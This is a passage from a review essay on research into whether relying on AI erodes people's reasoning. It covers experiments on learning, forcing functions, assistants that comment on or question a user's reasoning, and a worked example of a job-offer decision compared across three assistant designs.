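The evidence is clearest against the third premise, that nothing makes up for the lost practice. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any similar tool. On a test without AI straight afterwards, this group scored 6.7 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. About three quarters of that advantage remained a week later, when everyone also wrote a new essay without AI. In these essays, the students who had used AI the week before wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question.

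The students with AI spent as much time learning as the others, but they spent 12 percent less of it writing and 10 percent more reading and searching for information. Reading and searching replaced some of their writing practice and were more useful for learning. Students who mainly asked the model to explain things kept their higher test scores after they lost access to it, while those who had it draft their essays got better marks only while they could use it.

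The knowledge tests had only five questions each, and students who could use AI broke the rules more often on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the rule-breaking explains at most a modest part of the gain. Other evidence of benefits is weaker than it once seemed. The National Education Policy Center reports that a journal has retracted a prominent meta-analysis of 51 studies, which had claimed that ChatGPT greatly improves students' learning. Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis on programming that found AI made people more productive but had no significant effect on what they learned.

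The conflict with the fraction experiments is smaller than it looks. People get better at fractions by doing them, so a model that supplies the answers takes away the practice they need. Students learning how gene editing works need a clear explanation, which a model can give them. People learning to make decisions need both explanation and practice. A model can teach someone choosing a mortgage what a fixed rate is faster than she could find out by herself. But if it also weighs a higher fixed rate against the risk that a variable rate will rise, she gets no practice at weighing them herself.

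### From schoolwork to everyday decisions

The first premise, that people maintain their analytical reasoning by practising it, is the hardest to test and has the least direct support. The studies above show that people learn fractions, algebra and school subjects by working at them, but they don't show whether a general tendency to stop and think also needs regular exercise. The lasting effects of Bishop and colleagues' critical thinking course suggest that some reasoning habits are fairly durable once learned, although the students may have kept practising in the meantime.

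Of the tasks Liu and colleagues used, reading comprehension is the closest to a real decision. People had to understand two opposing arguments and work out where they disagreed, much as someone must after hearing conflicting advice about an operation. But they answered just three questions a few minutes after the help ended, so the results can't show that anyone's judgment had changed by the next day.

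*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they practised telling true claims from false ones. They judged claims more accurately after discussing them with an AI. Their accuracy before each discussion did not detectably improve from week to week, and their accuracy on new claims straight after a discussion declined over the month. They questioned the AI more in the early weeks and agreed with it more by the end. About a quarter of them said they were getting better at spotting misinformation when they were getting worse.

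This looks like the pattern that the erosion argument predicts, but *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes its main weakness, the lack of a comparison group without AI. People may instead have become bored with judging claims week after week, or the later claims may have been harder. The evidence is firmer that a month of corrections from an AI did not teach people to judge claims well without it.

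Other long-term evidence is self-reported. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times as they took up AI. The share who felt confident about solving difficult problems alone fell from 90.0 to 72.7 percent, and the share who felt confident about checking solutions to such problems fell from 85.7 to 68.1 percent. The percentages suggest a sample of only about twenty people, in which four people changing their answers would produce either drop. The paper calls this deskilling, but a drop in confidence can also mean that people were overconfident before, and the study did not test their ability.

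Everyday decisions also give people less feedback than schoolwork does. Someone who chooses a flat every few years may repeat the same mistake each time without knowing it. Unaided practice may therefore maintain her skill less than the erosion argument assumes, so she may have less to lose by relying on a model. If the model lists costs she has always overlooked, such as heating or the commute, she might even choose better the next time she decides without it.

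The habit of thinking before asking a model is probably more at risk than the skill of comparing options. Many people will still give some thought to large decisions, but those are rare. Small decisions come up every day, and a person can ask a model about each one in a few seconds, before forming a view of her own. She could do this for years without getting worse at any reasoning task a researcher sets, because being given the task prompts her to think.

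## Design choices that keep people reasoning

People who consult a model before thinking about a decision may never form their own view. Designers can try to prevent this by changing when the model's answer appears, for example by making people commit to their own answer first. They can also replace the model's recommendation with feedback on people's reasoning or questions for them to consider. Several of these designs get people to think more while they use them, but they also take more time and effort, and people don't always decide better.

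### Making people wait or answer first

Doctors sometimes use checklists, take a "time-out" before settling on a diagnosis, or make themselves rule out an alternative. These are cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgement and push people towards analytical reasoning at the moment they decide. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

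In the study, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates but a similar taste, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

The ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately. Of the three forcing designs, one made people answer first and then let them revise, another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

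| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Also chose it when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong about the source of carbohydrates, people followed it 64 percent of the time if its advice appeared immediately and 48 percent of the time with a forcing design. Even with a forcing design, people did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether answering first, waiting for the advice or having to click to see it helps most.

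Forcing did not improve accuracy across all the meals, apparently because it gained 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong but lost about 5 points on the rest, which nearly cancels out. The table implies that when the AI was right, people found the source about 72 percent of the time if the advice appeared at once and about 67 percent of the time with forcing. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, forcing would lower their overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79 percent of the time. This threshold is rough because the 5-point loss could be due to chance, but it suggests that designers should not delay every answer from a model that is usually right.

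Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, but these differences were not statistically significant. The main evidence that these designs make people less satisfied is that people who trusted or liked their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people least like the designs that best reduce overreliance. However, people who trust AI more may follow its mistakes whatever the design, which would produce the same correlation.

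Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among people with a high need for cognition, but only from 3 to 6 percent among the others, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. But the evidence for this is fairly weak, because both groups got much better at finding the source of carbohydrates when the AI was wrong (from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent). People with a high need for cognition also trusted and liked the forcing designs less. The others didn't seem to mind the designs, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter ones might suit this second group.

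More recent experiments have varied when people get help from language models. In the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment, advice available on request changed people's choices less than advice shown by default, including when the advice was poor. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, starting without the model helped people who had 30 minutes but not those who had 10, so delaying access seems to help only if people have enough time.

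People who answer before seeing a model's advice may still abandon a correct answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians answered alone first, but many gave up correct answers when wrong advice came with a citation.

### Comments on a person's own reasoning

A model can also start from a person's first thoughts. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 21 people, most of them experienced investors. Participants managed a portfolio for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old on a simulated trading platform with 31 funds. They first invested $10,000 without help, then revised the portfolio twice, once with each of two GPT-4o assistants.

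With RecommendAI, participants pressed a button and received suggestions about which funds to buy or sell. With ExtendAI, they first had to write down the trades they planned and their reasons. The assistant then returned their text with its comments in bold. It might point out that two biotechnology funds had different focuses and that holding both would spread the risk. The researchers had instructed it not to recommend particular funds. Participants could ask each assistant for help only once.

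| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the decision | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds people looked at | 12.9 of 31 | 19.7 of 31 |
| Average workload rating (higher means more effort) | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| People who said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| People who felt confident in their decision | 86% | 67% |
| People satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |
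| People who preferred it | 11 | 10 |

Participants' portfolios became more diverse with both assistants. Participants added slightly more countries with ExtendAI, an average of 3.0 against 2.3 with RecommendAI, but diversified slightly more across sectors with RecommendAI. These differences are small compared with the variation between participants, and Reicherts and colleagues didn't test them for statistical significance. There is better evidence that ExtendAI kept people involved, since they examined more funds with it and spent about eight minutes writing out their reasoning.

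Reicherts and colleagues suggest that the drop from high confidence to low satisfaction with RecommendAI may indicate overreliance. That is possible, but the gap in satisfaction between the two assistants amounts to only five people. Satisfaction also depended on how the simulated markets moved after each decision, and many participants wanted quick gains while the assistants gave long-term advice.

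People who write a plan before they see advice may commit to it too firmly and reject good advice. Participants who were still making up their minds found ExtendAI's comments useful, but those who had worked out a full plan tended to defend it. One admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy", and another worried that the assistant's agreement would make people overconfident. It would probably be better to ask people for a rough first view and their reasons for it than for a full plan.

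The even split in preference is surprising because studies of simple online tasks have found that people prefer systems that demand less effort. Some of these investors liked having something concrete to act on, while others felt RecommendAI excluded them from the decision. But the researchers recruited most of them through their own organisations and contacts, and people who invest for themselves may enjoy this kind of thinking more than most.

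A related design points out possible flaws in a person's argument by working out how changes to the details of a case would affect their conclusion. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested it on house price predictions, using a specialised AI model. The design reduced overreliance more than conventional AI advice did, but required more mental effort. People who were very familiar with AI were among those who benefited most.

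### Questions that expose a flaw

A model can ask a question that leads a person to a flaw instead of pointing it out. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether statements on divisive subjects were logically valid. Some received explanations from an AI system that was always correct, some received the same kind of information phrased as a question, and some received no feedback.

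Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* gives an example. A reader sees the argument that governments can't bring about equality of opportunity because Britain repealed a 2010 equality bill. The system asks whether the failure of one bill in Britain means that no other government action could succeed. The reader has to notice that the argument generalises from a single case.

People who received questions from an AI system were better at recognising flawed statements than those who received explanations or no feedback. They also became keener to check other sources before deciding, according to *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, MIT Media Lab's summary of the project.

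Questions worked better even than explanations that were always right. But a question such as "does it follow?" is a strong hint that it doesn't, so people may have learned to treat the questions as warnings. The reported gain is also limited to flawed statements, and someone who became more suspicious of every statement would catch more flaws too. A system that sometimes asked misleading questions would be a harder test, since a loaded question about a sound argument could lead people to abandon a correct judgement.

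Several newer systems ask writers questions about their essays. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes an assistant that identifies gaps in a writer's argument and asks about them. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) presents a similar tool for students but cautions that researchers still need to study how questioning works in longer writing and revision.

Explanations may be useful if they address a person's likely mistake. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites research in which explanations improved people's decision-making by comparing the model's answer with the one a person would probably give.

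### An agent that asks about major life decisions

Few personal decisions contain a logical error that a question could expose. In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) built a conversational agent for decisions such as whether to quit a job, buy a home or have a child, and recruited 128 people who were facing one. Participants first wrote down their thoughts alone, then exchanged at least ten messages with an agent that asked questions and gave no advice.

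The agent sorts a person's thoughts into three main categories: feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience. It scores each category by adding the number of thoughts to the number of supporting details. Suppose the woman with the job offer writes three thoughts about circumstances (pay, commute and contract) and supports them with two details. She also writes one thought about her feelings, that she dreads her old desk, and gives no supporting details. Circumstances score 3 + 2 = 5, feelings score 1 and experience scores 0.

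The agent then chooses, partly at random, between two kinds of question. An exploratory question would cover the neglected category, perhaps by asking what she learned from earlier job changes. A Socratic question would go deeper into a thought she had barely developed, perhaps by asking what she dreads about her desk. The agent updates its scores after each answer.

Half the participants used this agent, and the others used the same language model with a simpler instruction to ask questions that broadened and deepened their thinking about "head, heart, and gut". Of the participants whose agent kept scores, 72 percent said its questions helped them bring these perspectives together, compared with 44 percent of the others. The two groups were about equally likely to say the questions helped them elaborate on their thoughts (72 and 79 percent).

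Tarvirdians and colleagues also counted words associated with different kinds of thinking. People answering the simpler agent used much more cognitive language, such as words about causes and insights, than emotional or intuitive language. People answering the agent that kept scores used a more even mix of the three. This suggests that even a model that only asks questions can steer how people approach a decision, by repeatedly asking them to justify themselves.

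However, the scoring agent asked directly about emotions and past experiences, which people naturally describe with emotional words and past-tense verbs. The researchers counted past-tense verbs as a sign of intuition, so their word counts partly reflect the agent's questions. They acknowledge that such counts are not direct evidence of how people think.

Participants did not have to reach a decision, so the study can't show whether either agent led to better choices. Ten participants either complained that the agent only asked questions or said they had also expected advice.

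### Summaries during a search

Many decisions involve gathering information bit by bit and judging when to stop. Quan and Chin's assistant summarised people's notes and asked about their priorities. One version gave the gist and the other kept the details. For notes on two flats, a gist summary might be that the first is cheaper and the second is closer to work, while a verbatim summary would include the rents and travel times.

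In the second experiment, participants lost 3 points for each new fact and earned 50 for choosing the better option. The assistant improved accuracy most when important and unimportant facts came in random order, and the gist version then helped more than the verbatim one. Averaged over all arrangements of facts, the two versions led to about equally accurate choices.

The summary format also affected how people searched. People systematically compared the two options in 31 percent of early searches with verbatim summaries, compared with 11 percent with gist summaries. They switched back and forth without a clear pattern more often with gist summaries (20 percent) than with verbatim summaries (2 percent).

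In this experiment, people stopped at about the right point almost equally often with gist and verbatim summaries (44 and 42 percent of the time). This gives little support to Quan and Chin's plausible suggestion that gist summaries also help people recognise when they know enough. People with either version gathered more facts than those without the assistant, even though they lost points for each one. Because the comparison group had no assistant, the better choices could have come from taking notes, reading the summaries or answering the questions.

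Participants who had described themselves as more rational deciders before the experiment tended to ask for more summaries (a correlation of .36). Quan and Chin tested many correlations, so this one may be due to chance. If it is real, optional help with reasoning may mostly reach people who already reason systematically.

### Reasoning that users can edit

A model can also do much of the reasoning while people correct it along the way. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes a system of the same name that works from a report and a question the user provides. It sets out its reasoning in steps, including the goal, its assumptions, a comparison of the options and the likely consequences. Users can edit each step before the system generates the next.

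Suppose a student asks which career to choose. The system's reasoning might include the assumption that he can learn a technical skill quickly, with a link to a passage in the report that contradicts it. The system switches off contradicted assumptions by default, but he can switch them back on if they are true for him. He can also use sliders to change how much each criterion counts, which reorders the options. These changes affect the steps that follow, whereas people can usually only read the reasoning that ordinary chatbots display.

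Thirteen people used Criticality for one decision and ChatGPT 5 Pro for another, and wrote a rationale for each. Raters who did not know which system people had used judged the rationales written with Criticality to be better, and participants often preferred Criticality. But Criticality produces a summary with reasons, trade-offs and links to evidence, so a better rationale may come more from the system than from the person. It also has a button that fixes weak points automatically, which lets users improve the displayed reasoning without doing much themselves.

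Before building the system, Chang and colleagues asked five professionals what kind of guidance they would want. Four preferred direct recommendations, one preferred Socratic questions, and none wanted provocations, which challenge the user's thinking. The professionals called provocations confrontational and vague. *It makes you think* (2025) argues that provocations can restore some of the critical thinking people lose when they work with AI. Both views could be right, since people may benefit from provocations even if they dislike them.

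### One job offer and three models

Suppose the new job would pay the woman $6,000 a year more after tax but add 40 minutes to her commute each way. She liked the people who interviewed her. She hasn't noticed that the contract requires her to repay her signing bonus if she leaves within a year.

She gives both contracts and a few facts about the jobs to a model designed to make recommendations. It recommends that she accept because the pay and prospects are better and the commute is manageable. The model has selected the criteria, weighed them and reached a conclusion. She can still question whether the commute is manageable for her, but she first has to notice that the model made that judgement. If the model missed the bonus clause, nothing in its answer prompts her to look for one.

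With an extending model, she first writes that she wants to accept because of the pay and the team, and that she can live with the commute. The model adds a comment that the extra travel comes to about 293 hours over 220 working days, so the raise works out to about $20 for each additional hour of travel. Another comment notes that she hasn't mentioned the bonus clause. She chose the criteria herself and still has to decide whether $20 an hour is worth it. But the model found the gaps for her, and she may not look for others.

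A questioning model prompts her to say what would make the commute acceptable and what could lead her to leave within a year. She might answer the first question by working out the hours, or just by saying she likes podcasts. The second might lead her to reread the contract, or she might just say she plans to stay. This design leaves almost all the reasoning to her, and the model's output contains few claims that could be wrong. But she could finish the conversation without learning about the clause.

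| | Recommending model | Extending model | Questioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what matters | model | person | person |
| Finding missing facts | model | mostly model | person |
| Weighing the considerations | model | person | person |
| Reaching a first conclusion | model | person | person, if she reaches one |
| Main risk | she accepts a judgement that doesn't suit her | she defends her first plan | she misses something the model could have told her |

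She could also combine them by writing down a rough view, asking the model to check the facts and look for gaps, and answering a few questions about what she wants. The model would then help with things like contract terms, where its information is probably better than hers, while she judges how much the commute or her colleagues matter.

### Effort, speed and easier tools

ExtendAI took about nine minutes longer than RecommendAI. If the woman values fifteen minutes at $10, as in the earlier example, those nine minutes are worth $6 to her. That is trivial for a decision about a job but more than most people would spend on choosing a recipe. An assistant that required a written rationale for every small question would waste a lot of time, and people would soon type anything to get past it.

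Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This makes sense, but the system would need to estimate when its own answer is likely to be wrong. High stakes would be easier to detect, for instance when someone asks about surgery or a mortgage. The system could also distinguish questions of fact, where a direct answer is usually best, from questions about what the person values.

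Experiments also tend to overstate how well demanding designs would work in practice, because participants can't switch to an easier tool, whereas people outside a study can usually open ordinary ChatGPT in another browser tab. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people with forcing designs found the source of carbohydrates 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for people who saw advice at once. If a third of the people with forcing designs had switched to a system that showed advice at once, and had done no better than its other users, their group's average would have dropped to about 21 percent.

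Some people seem willing to switch. In Reicherts and colleagues' study, 86 percent said they would use something like RecommendAI in real life, and 76 percent said the same of ExtendAI.

Tarvirdians and colleagues suggest letting users switch between questions and advice within one tool. This could keep people from leaving, but many would probably go straight to the advice. When Liu and colleagues gave people an assistant for fraction problems, 61 percent used it mainly to get answers. A compromise would be to offer advice only after a person has answered one or two questions, so that she has at least a rough view to compare it with.

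Designers also can't assume that more friction improves judgement. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with the people who will use the system. Rewards and immediate feedback made Shaw and Nave's participants check more carefully, but an assistant can seldom offer either for a decision about a job or a relationship.

### Which designs researchers tested without the model

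A design that makes people think while they use it may not change how they think afterwards. Most of the studies in this section did not test for a lasting effect. Reicherts et al. and Tarvirdians et al. had people work alone before they used an assistant, but not after. Quan and Chin gave no unaided test at the end, and Chang et al.'s participants had AI help with both decisions. Buçinca et al. compared the forcing designs only while people were using them, and Danry et al.'s result is for people who had the questions in front of them.

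Studies of three designs from earlier sections later tested people without the model. The designs were the mathematics tutor that gave hints, Maier and colleagues' assistant that gave full answers only on request, and the Behavioural Insights Team's questions. None of the tests showed a gain, but the first two suggest that careful design can prevent a loss of unaided performance in mathematics.

ExtendAI would be fairly easy to test in the same way. Researchers could add a final round in which people invest alone, and compare those who had used only ExtendAI with those who had used only RecommendAI. Researchers could then check whether the ExtendAI group built more diverse portfolios, and whether its members still wrote down their reasons before trading when nobody asked them to.
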